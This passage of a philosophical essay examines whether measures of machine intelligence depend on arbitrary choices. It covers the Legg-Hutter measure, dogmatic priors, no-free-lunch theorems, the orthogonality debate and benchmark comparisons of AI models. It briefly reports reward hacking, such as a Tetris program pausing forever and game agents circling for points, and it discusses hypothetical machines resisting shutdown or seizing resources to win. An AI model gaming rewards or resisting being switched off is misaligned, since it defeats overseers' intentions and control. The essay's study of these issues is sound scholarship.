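| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
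|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

A is four times as intelligent as B on one machine and a quarter as intelligent on the other, though neither agent has changed. C comes first on both machines. Legg and Hutter had this sort of case in mind when they predicted that the choice between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents, which do well in many kinds of environment. But even C's lead depends on the weights. If environment 1 keeps its weight of 1/2 and the weight of environment 2 falls to 1/32, A scores 0.5 and C about 0.48.

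Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proved that these differences need not average out in the real measure, even though it has infinitely many environments. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he explains that for any environment there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly half its expected reward in that one environment. The choice of machine can therefore reduce "universal" intelligence to little more than skill at a single task, such as playing chess or switching on the hall light.

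### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further and showed that the choice of machine can give the best agent a low score and a useless one a high score on the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent.

Leike and Hutter's main device is what they call a "dogmatic prior". A prior assigns a weight to each possible environment before any evidence comes in. Leike and Hutter pick any policy that a computer could follow, such as "always do nothing", and construct a special environment around it. While the agent follows the policy, this environment produces the same observations and rewards as the ordinary mixture of environments would. If the agent departs from the policy even once, it never gets a reward again, an outcome they call "hell". They then choose a reference machine that gives the special environment a very large weight.

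Suppose the special environment gets 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. An AIXI built with these weights assigns a probability of about 99% to disobedience leading to hell. Its expected reward for disobeying is at most about 0.0099, even if the ordinary mixture would give it the highest possible reward. So it keeps obeying as long as its expected reward for obeying is above 0.01.

Experience can't correct this, because the special environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions as long as the agent obeys. The agent could find out that the threat was empty only by disobeying, and it rates the risk as too high. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and gets a reward for each correct guess. If the policy gets every third digit right, a dogmatic AIXI gets a third of the possible reward, although it could get half on average by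 tossing a coin.

Several results follow:

- An AIXI that has the highest possible score on its own machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. To get this result, Leike and Hutter choose a policy that does terribly by the other machine's weights and make AIXI dogmatic about it.
- The measure can be rigged against a given AIXI. They look at the first action it takes and give nearly all the weight to an environment in which that action leads to hell and every other action leads to full reward forever. That AIXI then scores almost 0, while the best agents score almost 1.
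- Any policy that a computer could follow comes arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. On a suitable machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent thing an agent can do.

Leike and Hutter overstate a little when they conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Once someone has chosen the machine, every agent has a definite score whatever anyone thinks of it, just as a building has a definite height once people have agreed whether to include the mast. Leike and Hutter's proofs show only that perverse machines exist, and they themselves say such machines should count as unnatural. The proofs don't show that the machines computer scientists would normally choose disagree about any two agents people might want to compare. But the results refute the claim that the formula leaves nothing to choose.

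### No agent is worse than another at everything

The weights cause no trouble when one agent dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The dominant agent ranks higher whatever the weights, as long as they are all positive. In the table above, an agent that earned 1 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2 would dominate A.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. Economists call an option Pareto optimal when no other option dominates it, and in this sense every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing.

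To prove this, suppose that a clever agent seems to dominate a stupid one. If it gets more reward in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. One can describe an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the stupid agent's next action and nothing to any other agent. The clever agent does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the stupid one. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because every agent has some that keep any rival from dominating it. Excluding uncomputable or infinitely complex environments wouldn't avoid this result, since a buddy environment needs only a finite number of states.

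Hutter had proved years earlier that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Hibbard repeats the result but adds that some agents certainly do better than AIXI on Earth, because they start out knowing a lot about it. He wouldn't recommend riding in a self-driving car that AIXI controlled. Google's car would drive better, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

### No free lunch

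A better-known group of results leads to a similar conclusion about search and learning methods. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a "no free lunch" theorem for search. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) summarizes it as showing that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible function from one finite set to another, if all the functions are weighted equally.

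Three closed boxes are enough to see why. Each may or may not contain a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. You open the boxes one at a time, in any order, and want to find a prize quickly. Whatever your method, you find one in the first box you open in four of the eight arrangements, in the second box in two, and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no prize. Seeing what is in one box doesn't help you predict what is in the others, because every possible combination of their contents occurs equally often.

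In one of Wolpert's examples, the aim is to find the lowest point of a landscape. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that always heads uphill does as well as one that always heads downhill. In another, two scientists choose among the same theories. The first picks the theory that did best on data held back for testing, and the second picks the one that did worst. A related theorem for learning implies that, without some assumption about the problems they face, there is no reason to expect the first scientist to predict new cases better.

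The theorem for search counts only the new places a method looks, so a method loses nothing by trying to open the same box twice. The theorem also holds only for certain sets of problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report that all methods have equal averages on a finite set of functions if and only if every function is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. For the boxes, closed under permutation means that shuffling the contents of any arrangement in the set gives another arrangement in the set. If there is exactly one prize and it could be in any box, this condition holds and no order of opening is better than another. If the prize is never in the right-hand box, the condition fails, and anyone who opens that box first wastes a turn.

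Igel and Toussaint say that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to have this property. For example, turning a shower tap slightly usually changes the temperature slightly, but if the temperatures were shuffled among the tap's positions, a slight turn could change it a lot. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* also found that the result disappears for functions on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

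Some critics argue that the No Free Lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because they don't give all environments the same weight. They are right that it doesn't apply, but *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) argues that this kind of reply misses the theorem's main lesson. Wolpert shows that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the probabilities of the problems it meets. The calculation has the same form as Υ, in which each problem's weight multiplies the result on that problem. Unequal weights alone don't favour any particular method, because different unequal weights favour different methods. If one method beats another under some sets of probabilities, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. Wolpert says that people who have tried to refute the theorem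 using the theory of program length have just assumed particular weights and found that some methods do better under them.

So the theorem shows that any claim that one method is better than another depends on an assumption about the problems. It doesn't show that all agents are equally intelligent or that a general-purpose learner is impossible. Legg and Hutter state their assumption about the problems openly, but it still needs a good justification.

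### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the choice to simple reference machines, and Hibbard agrees that it may help to pick, for example, the machine with the fewest internal states. A machine with very few parts would have little room for a hidden bias toward chess. The precaution is sensible but doesn't identify a unique machine, since one could equally well count symbols, or some combination of symbols and states. Using simplicity to choose the standard of simplicity is also slightly circular.

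A more ambitious idea is to identify the natural machines by comparing machines with one another. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller in 2010. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with a move more likely when the translator it required was short. If the process had settled down, the machines it visited most often could have been considered the natural ones, but he found that it never settles down.

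Leike and Hutter also consider accepting only machines that can translate to and from some standard machine with short programs, but they point out that this moves the problem to the choice of standard machine. Judging by their figures, a limit on translator length may also be least effective against the silliest biases. A machine rigged to make an agent follow a favoured policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so needs a translator of at most 7 bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, which could be long for a complicated policy but is very short for "do nothing".

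None of this proves that no natural machine exists. Perhaps all the reasonable candidates would rank any pair of agents that people care about in the same order, so the choice between them wouldn't matter. Legg and Hutter report that the order of the very simple agents they considered wasn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. They only expect this to hold for more capable agents, and it would be hard to check because nobody can compute the scores.

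### Treating environments as voters

Alexander asks only which of two agents is more intelligent, without giving either a score. He treats the environments as voters in an election. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, by whatever margin, or for a tie if they earn the same. Alexander argues that the margins mean little because for every environment there is another just like it except that all the rewards are 10,000 times larger.

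Somebody still has to choose a rule for turning the votes into a result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options and finitely many voters, only a dictatorship can satisfy two modest conditions: the outcome respects unanimous preferences, and the group's choice between two options depends only on how voters rank those two. In the example of A and B, with two environments, one environment would have to decide every comparison. Alexander shows that this would be a bad test of intelligence, because for any agent there is another that ignores everything it observes, repeats the moves the original agent made in that environment, and earns exactly the same reward.

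With infinitely many voters there are other possibilities. Each corresponds to what mathematicians call a free ultrafilter, which here is a list of the groups of environments that are big enough to win. Any group that contains a winning group also wins, and the environments that two winning groups share also form a winning group. For every group, either it wins or the remaining environments together win. No single environment wins by itself. Alexander proves that comparisons made this way are consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

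The method is ingenious, but it still requires a choice of voters and ultrafilter. There are many free ultrafilters, and mathematicians have proved both that they exist and that nobody can write down a concrete example. Different sets of voters and different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander accepts this and thinks it is an advantage, since different electorates might measure different kinds of intelligence. For example, if all the voters are environments where the agent plays against chess programs, the election compares skill at chess. He says that when a definition must depend on arbitrary choices, a philosopher should leave them as explicit settings instead of hiding them in the definition.

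One of Alexander's results shows how much the setting can matter. It concerns a hybrid agent that behaves exactly like A in environments whose first observation is an even number and exactly like B in all the others. By his method, the hybrid always ties with A or with B. Only one of the two groups of environments decides the comparison, so the hybrid's behavior in the other group makes no difference, though a measure of general ability should take both into account.

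Attitude to risk is another hidden choice. Alexander compares an agent with a cautious version of itself that stops playing once it has earned a total reward of 1. If environments never take rewards away, the cautious version can't do better than the original. If they can, the original may earn more in some environments and lose everything in others. Alexander says that which one is more intelligent should then depend on how risk-averse we are. This is close to Carrico's complaint, though Alexander reached it through set theory.

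### Describing the world or stating a purpose

Whether someone who decides which environments count has also said what the intelligence is for depends on what they leave out. An environment in Legg and Hutter's sense includes both what happens after each action and which results earn reward. In a kitchen, for example, dropping a cup on a stone floor usually breaks it, but the agent could earn reward for whole cups, for broken cups or for neither.

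Leaving out worlds that work very differently from ours is only a way of describing our world. Someone who wants to know how an agent would do on Earth has good reason to ignore worlds where cups fall upward, or where a single disobedient act leads to eternal hell, whether or not she wants the agent to succeed.

Such a description assumes that the past is some guide to the future. Wolpert notes that learning from experience which problems the real world contains is itself a learning problem, to which his theorems also apply, and he connects this difficulty with David Hume's eighteenth-century doubts about that assumption. But people can make the assumption without sharing a purpose. Wolpert observes that scientists dispute almost every other built-in preference of their learning methods, but none disputes testing theories on new data. The critics of intelligence tests also rely on the assumption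 when they cite studies of how those tests have affected people.

The choice of rewards is different, because an examiner can't learn from how cups fall how much weight to give to keeping them whole. The examiner could weight goals by how many people have them. That number is a fact about people, and using it wouldn't imply approval of the goals, since plenty of people want to cheat their customers. But it would still reflect more interest in human goals than in others. Legg and Hutter joke that if success meant leaving many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Few people would accept that result, presumably because they object to the choice of goal, since bacteria do leave many offspring.

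The examiner's purpose can still be very broad, such as "the sorts of things people try to do". The reply largely succeeds if it means only that nobody has to pick a single goal, but the examiner still has to make some choice among goals. An agent that learns quickly, remembers what it has learned and plans ahead will beat a forgetful and impulsive one at most human goals. But when one agent is better at contracts and the other at repairs, as with A and B in the table, the examiner has to say how much each skill counts.

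### Whose reward it is

Even a complete list of goals with agreed weights would not settle whose goals they are. In the formula, reward is a number the agent receives from outside. Legg and Hutter concede that, strictly speaking, the world contains no rewards, only states that someone or something interprets as good or bad for the agent. They say a more accurate model would have three parts, with a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. They made this system part of the environment to simplify the mathematics.

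In Anthropic's market, one environment might reward a bargaining agent for raising the price of the broken bike, and another might reward it for lowering the price. The sum includes both environments, and a very intelligent agent would do well in either. Its score would be the same whether it worked for the seller who received $65 or the colleague who paid that amount.

The reward can also differ from what the agent's owner wants. If the seller wants to give a friend a fair deal but the agent earns reward only for dollars, an agent with a higher score may serve the seller worse. Hibbard objects that rewards from the environment can't express ethical preferences. He would keep AIXI's way of learning about the world but give the agent a separate measure of which outcomes are good, based on what people value.

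The agent also does not judge whether the reward is worth having. Legg and Hutter considered letting it control its own rewards and concluded that this would make their framework meaningless, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever. They compare this to a person taking drugs. Their definition works only if the goal comes from outside the agent.

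## The view that intelligence includes choosing good ends

Legg and Hutter's perfect agent never evaluates whether its reward is worth having. Some philosophers and psychologists think that an agent that can't evaluate this, or does so badly, lacks part of intelligence. If they are right, nobody can fully assess a system's intelligence without some view of which ends are good.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

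The oldest version of the distinction behind this view is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness (*deinotēs*) is the ability to reach whatever target a person has. Aristotle praised it when the target is noble, but thought it merely ruthless (or "mere smartness", in another translation) when the target is bad. Practical wisdom (*phronēsis*) requires both cleverness and a good target. He reasoned that anyone working out what to do has to start from a premise about what is best, and that wickedness distorts a person's view of that premise. He concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

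Suppose two executors are dividing an estate. One looks for the quickest way to give the heirs their fair shares, and the other for the safest way to keep a painting for himself. They may plan equally well. Aristotle would call both clever, but he would say that only the honest one could be wise. He would also say that the dishonest executor is mistaken about what is best, not just different in his tastes. Someone who doubts that there are truths about what is best can still prefer the honest executor, but can't say that he reasons better.

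*"Superintelligence" as Caricature* (2026), a paper for the November meeting of the American Academy of Religion, argues that what Bostrom calls intelligence is what Aristotle calls cleverness. It adds that because cleverness is an excellence bound up with a deficiency, it can't properly belong to God, and people who enhance it in themselves become caricatures of God. Bostrom could accept Aristotle's term without changing his position, since his claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal is very close to what Aristotle says about cleverness.

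### The cook in the burning house

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, argue that common sense already involves the kind of judgment Aristotle had in mind. Their main example is a man who makes excellent omelets but keeps cooking one while the fire alarm sounds and his house burns down. He is good at what they call efficient task-completion but lacks intelligent engagement in activity, which means deciding well when, where, how and why to do something, given everything else he could be doing.

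The cook may know how fire spreads, but Hasselberger and Lott say that he fails mainly because he doesn't recognize what matters. They complain that AI researchers usually treat common sense as a sort of everyday physics and psychology for predicting what will happen, and so leave out judgments of importance.

Someone who thinks intelligence is only about means could also call the cook foolish, because he presumably wants to stay alive, keep his house and make more omelets, and staying is a terrible way to achieve those ends. The two views disagree only about a man who wants nothing except to finish this omelet. Hasselberger and Lott would still call him foolish, while someone who holds the means-only view would just call him strange.

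Another of their examples, hosting a good party, is harder to explain in this way. Someone locking a door knows exactly what would count as success, but a host has to work out what would make this party good for these guests. The music and the conversation are parts of the good party, not steps toward a separate result. Hasselberger and Lott argue that people show intelligence in how they specify such ends, as well as in how they reach them. The Legg–Hutter measure leaves out the specifying of ends, because each environment already contains a rule for what earns reward.

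They apply the same idea to AI. A machine with many separate skills would be like a Swiss Army knife, and it would still need to judge which skill a situation calls for. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any person, would keep playing even if its data center were on fire. Another program, trained to play Tetris, learned to pause the game so that it could never lose.

Hasselberger and Lott also reject the idea that engineers could build a human-level AI with no particular values and add the right ones later. An agent that treated nothing as more important than anything else couldn't act intelligently in their sense, so engineers would have no intelligent system to add values to. They think wisdom is perfected common sense, and they suggest that AI researchers who want human-level intelligence should aim for wise machines. They leave open whether anyone could or should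 build one.

Most of Hasselberger and Lott's examples are game-playing programs, but a current chatbot will readily tell a cook to leave a burning kitchen. They could answer that giving this advice isn't the same as caring whether the cook gets out, but then the machine seems to lack motive more than judgment. Their argument about values also supports a weaker conclusion than Aristotle wanted, because they say that practical intelligence requires a range of *intelligible* values, which plenty of bad people have.

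### From a person's own goals to a wider good

Robert Sternberg, an American psychologist, changed sides in this dispute. In his theory of "successful intelligence", he judged people by whether they achieved what they wanted in life within their society, so Legg and Hutter could use his definition to support theirs. In his 2021 book *Adaptive Intelligence*, he instead judged intelligence by its contribution to a wider good, including the survival of humanity. He pointed out that average IQ rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet people with these higher scores were failing to deal with problems such as climate change.

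This is a good reason to doubt that IQ measures everything a society needs, but a weaker reason to redefine intelligence, because the failures may come from selfishness or from the difficulty of getting billions of people to cooperate. Judging ability by its effect on humanity also has strange results. Thomas Midgley helped develop CFCs in the 1920s as a safer gas for refrigerators. In 1974, thirty years after his death, chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. By this standard, their warning was evidence that Midgley was less intelligent than people had thought.

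Sternberg could answer that we should judge Midgley by what he intended and could have foreseen. But the ordinary idea of intelligence already includes foresight, so this answer would add only good intentions. Sternberg had already given that combination of intelligence and good intentions another name in 1998, when he defined wisdom as applying what one knows toward a common good.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, and that stories about a brilliant machine turning the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic. But an organism's survival isn't always a good end from the point of view of others. A mosquito's senses, for example, help it find people to bite.

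It is also unclear how far the biology applies to machines. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that engineers can train a system to do extremely well on almost any reward function, even one as simple as a video game score. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever because this collected points. Dung leaves open whether equally arbitrary rewards could produce a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they couldn't, having that ability would limit which goals a machine could have, though the limits wouldn't necessarily be moral.

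### Two notions of intelligence in one argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligent AI rely on two meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct the warning like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people couldn't control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction.

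Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably. In premise 1, "intelligence" means general intelligence, so a superintelligent machine would greatly outperform people at nearly everything they can do. People can reflect on and revise their goals, so the machine should be able to as well. In premise 2, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. If the word means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

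Müller and Cannon question whether instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A chess program that considers only the board isn't a threat to anyone. To become one, it would have to realize that it could win more often by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its view this far would stop short of asking whether winning at chess is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can work out that it won't win if somebody turns it off, but is assumed to be unable to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

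Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to the commander of an army, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes. The commander may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this example doesn't fully support them, because giving up a smaller goal for a larger one is still instrumental reasoning. To support their view, the commander would have to ask whether she should be fighting the war at all.

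### Reflecting on a goal without changing it

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent machine could question its own goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would therefore ask whether switching to protecting ecosystems would lead to more paperclips. The answer would almost always be no, so it would keep its goal.

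Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip machine changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip machine does so, the more powerful machine promises to maintain 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip machine agrees, because changing its goal is now the best way to get paperclips.

He also denies that the Go program is missing an insight. Intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, and if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" when the program uses it, the program is right not to believe that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. This argument assumes much of what is in dispute, since Müller and Cannon think that some goals really are better than others, whatever an agent happens to want.

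Häggström considers that possibility as well. The paperclip machine should give up paperclips if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but admits that if they do, his defence of fixed goals is partly circular. He also suggests that the nearest human equivalent to the machine's dedication may be an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. He means the addict as an example of knowing what you want, though Aristotle might have used the same example to show that cleverness doesn't include choosing good ends.

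Dung's version of the reply depends less on what "better" means. A superintelligent machine might give the best available answers to moral questions and write excellent papers on ethics without wanting to act on any of it. He compares such a machine to amoralists, people who understand morality well but are unmoved by it, as psychopaths may be.

Many philosophers, called moral internalists, deny that this is possible, because they think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive to avoid it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward internalism. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everybody, internalists would conclude that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong, but the machine would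 be just as dangerous.

The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people sometimes change what they live for after thinking about it. Häggström's argument doesn't explain this well, because he assumes an agent with one final goal that is clear to it. People have many loosely ranked aims and can use some to criticize others. A father who values both his career and his children may conclude that he has been wrong about his career. A machine with a similar mixture of aims might do the same. But its intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee that it ended up with good aims, because that would depend on which aims it started with.

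### Beneficial machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries about machines with bad ends, but his definition of intelligence doesn't require good ones. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted by Müller and Cannon, he says a thing is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to achieve its own aims, given what it knows. He criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine an objective to pursue. The machine may achieve a badly chosen objective and cause harm, much as King Midas starved after he was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold.

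Russell's alternative is to aim for beneficial machines, whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives instead of their own. Such a machine would start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. This uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. Suppose a household robot estimates a 70% chance that its owner would value a plan at +10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −10. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 4. Giving her the chance to switch the robot off first raises the expected value to 7, if she does so exactly when the plan is bad. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain that she wants the plan, or if she is too likely to misjudge it.

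On this approach, "for whom?" is a question about whether a machine is beneficial, so people can still call a dangerous machine intelligent. This is clearer than using "intelligent" to mean both capable and beneficial. But Russell still has to say who "we" are. In Anthropic's market, for example, the seller of the broken bike and the colleague who bought it wanted different prices.

Even perfect knowledge of what everyone wants wouldn't always be enough. Suppose three siblings inherit a house and ask a machine to do what they want with it:

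| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sell it | Rent it out | Keep it for holidays |
| Ben | Rent it out | Keep it for holidays | Sell it |
| Cara | Keep it for holidays | Sell it | Rent it out |

Two of the three prefer selling to renting, two prefer renting to keeping, and two prefer keeping to selling. Whichever option the machine chooses, a majority would prefer another. It could take into account how strongly each of them feels, but then somebody has to decide how to compare Ana's disappointment with Ben's.

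Some objectives arguably shouldn't count at all. A thief's wish to empty his neighbour's bank account is a human objective, and an engineer who tells a machine to ignore it has made a moral judgment about ends. Russell's definition of "intelligent" leaves out that judgment, but people still have to make it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that when large corporations alone promote their visions of AGI, power decides whose values prevail, regardless of legitimacy.

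### A fraudster who never gets caught

Suppose a man runs a fake investment fund for twenty years. He wins the trust of accountants, anticipates regulators' questions, and knows which clients are about to withdraw their money. He retires rich, and his clients lose their pensions. If intelligence includes choosing good ends, he lacks part of it.

Aristotle doesn't require this conclusion. He called ruthless people clever, and would deny only that the fraudster is practically wise. The fraudster is a harder case for Hasselberger and Lott, because he would certainly leave a burning house and is very good at judging what a situation calls for. They could reply that he misjudges what matters in life, but that means he is unwise. If it also means he is unintelligent, we need another word for the ability he used to fool the accountants.

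Ordinary usage doesn't entirely support separating intelligence from morality. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) had people in Britain read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Readers rated both as less intelligent when they were low in morality, and rated an immoral Tom as especially unintelligent. But Myers and Everett defined morality partly as an ability to make good decisions and as "knowing to do the right thing", so readers may have taken low morality to include poor understanding. Readers also weren't told that Tom was good at getting what he wanted. The ratings therefore show what people guess about someone's intelligence from his morals, but not how they would rate a man they knew had fooled regulators for twenty years.

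The fraudster is better described as intelligent but not wise. To catch him, investigators need to know how well he plans. They would need to know the same about an AI system that ran the fund, because it would be just as able to take the pensions whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

The word "intelligence" can mislead even when it is defined narrowly. In a later experiment, Myers and Everett told readers to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI had. Readers still expected the more intelligent one to be more motivated to help others and avoid harm.

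## Whether the choice of tasks changes which system ranks highest

People who agree that intelligence means skill at reaching goals can still disagree about which system has more of it. Suppose they test three systems on coding and counselling and score each task from 0 to 1.

| System | Coding | Counselling | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
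| C | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

A leads B by 0.3 on coding and trails by 0.2 on counselling, so A has the higher weighted average only if coding gets more than 40% of the weight. A software company might rank A first and a helpline might rank B first, even if both use the same correct results.

System C ranks first whatever the weights, because it dominates the other two. We can therefore call C the best of the three without saying what anyone wants it for. But its dominance doesn't rank A against B, and it holds only for the tasks on the list. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another over every computable environment. One system can easily dominate on a short list of tasks, but adding a task it does badly can end that dominance.

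But a critic who disputes C's place has to name such a task and show that somebody cares about it. Saying that rankings depend on purposes isn't enough if every purpose anyone has mentioned gives the same ranking.

### No leading model wins everything

The best AI models look more like A and B than like C. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a table of results that included a test Astra clearly lost. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces some of the rows, Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. But Vellum, copying from the same table, puts Astra ahead by 97.6% to 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. If only those two tests counted, Fable 5.1 would have the higher average if Humanity's Last Exam got more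 than about 56% of the weight.

OpenAI had no reason to understate its own model's performance, so the model's loss is probably better evidence than its win. Vellum adds that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

OpenAI also called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". But in the table that noze copied, Astra scored 67.0 on an index of coding agents, just behind Fable 5.1 at 67.2 and the older Fable 5 at 68.1. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through a computer's command line. OpenAI's claim is reasonable for some kinds of software work and doubtful for others.

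The ranking of newer models also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9% to 61.2% on a software test but lost to it 51.4% to 53.9% on a test of business workflows.

Luck explains some of these split results. Suppose one system is better than another at all nine tasks in a test set, but each test is noisy enough that the better system scores higher only 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it scores higher on all nine only about 13% of the time. So a split result doesn't prove that two systems have different strengths, especially when the margins are small.

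Models from different generations are easier to rank. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra beat OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by 59.1% to 39.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and by 33.2% to 28.2% on a test of reading long professional documents. Sol may well be better at something, but a person choosing between the two would prefer it only for an unusual purpose or on a tight budget.

Replacing tests with votes can also change the leader. On Arena, users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. For the week of 12 October, the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 1,525 points and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,507. On Artificial Analysis's test-based index later that month, Opus 5.5 led Argon 58 to 50, though Opus ran at a higher effort setting there than on Arena. Argon's 18-point lead on Arena is small. Under the usual formula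 for such ratings, users would prefer its answer to Opus's about 53% of the time.

### When the weights hardly matter

Defenders of a single ranking can reply that A and B are exceptions. If systems that code well usually counsel well too, one system in most pairs will be better at both, and changing the weights given to the tasks will seldom change the order.

Statistics shows how far this goes. Standardize the scores on two tasks, so that both have the same average and the same spread, and let *r* be the correlation between them. One examiner weights the tasks equally. Another gives coding 80% of the weight and counselling 20%. The correlation between their composite scores is:

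√((1 + r) / (1.36 + 0.64r))

If the scores follow a bell curve, we can also calculate how often the two examiners would disagree about which of two randomly chosen systems ranks higher.

| Correlation between the tasks | Correlation between the composites | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 17% |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 26% |

When scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.8, the examiners agree on which system ranks higher in about 94% of pairs, even though one of them counts coding four times as heavily as counselling. They still agree on most pairs when the scores are unrelated, because each examiner's composite includes both tasks. They disagree often only if systems that are good at one task tend to be bad at the other.

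In 1976, the psychologist Howard Wainer argued that weighting measures equally usually predicts an outcome nearly as well as using the best possible weights, provided that each measure points in the right direction. Three years later, Robyn Dawes gave examples in which simple sums did better than expert judgment, including predictions of how graduate students would perform. But these predictions could be checked against what later happened. To check a composite score for AI in the same way, someone must first choose an outcome, such as sales or patients' recovery, and that means saying what the ability is for.

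### The general factor in people

The idea that abilities rise together comes from research on people. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later research, which has found the pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests, and has found that *g* predicts education, job performance and health.

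A common way to estimate the factor is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the standardized test scores that varies most from person to person. If two tests correlate at 0.8, the first component accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. It accounts for 50% if the two tests are unrelated, but only about 10% with ten unrelated tests, so the percentage means little without the number of tests. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% across a varied set of tests.

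For ranking, it matters more whether different sets of tests put people in the same order. Krakauer cites a 2004 study in which the general factors (*g*) from independently designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. If this held everywhere, the critics' complaint that somebody has to choose the tests would matter little in practice. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li quote the psychologist Ian Deary as saying that researchers have long worried that the nature of *g* might vary between sets of tests.

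Psychologists also dispute what causes the factor. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that tests would also correlate if each drew on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlapped. According to a later theory, abilities help one another grow during childhood. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical *g*, which summarizes the correlations, from a psychological *g* that would cause them. The dispute doesn't affect how people rank on the tests they took, but it matters for predicting how they would do on a very different test, because the correlation may not continue beyond the abilities that the existing tests share.

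### The general factor in AI

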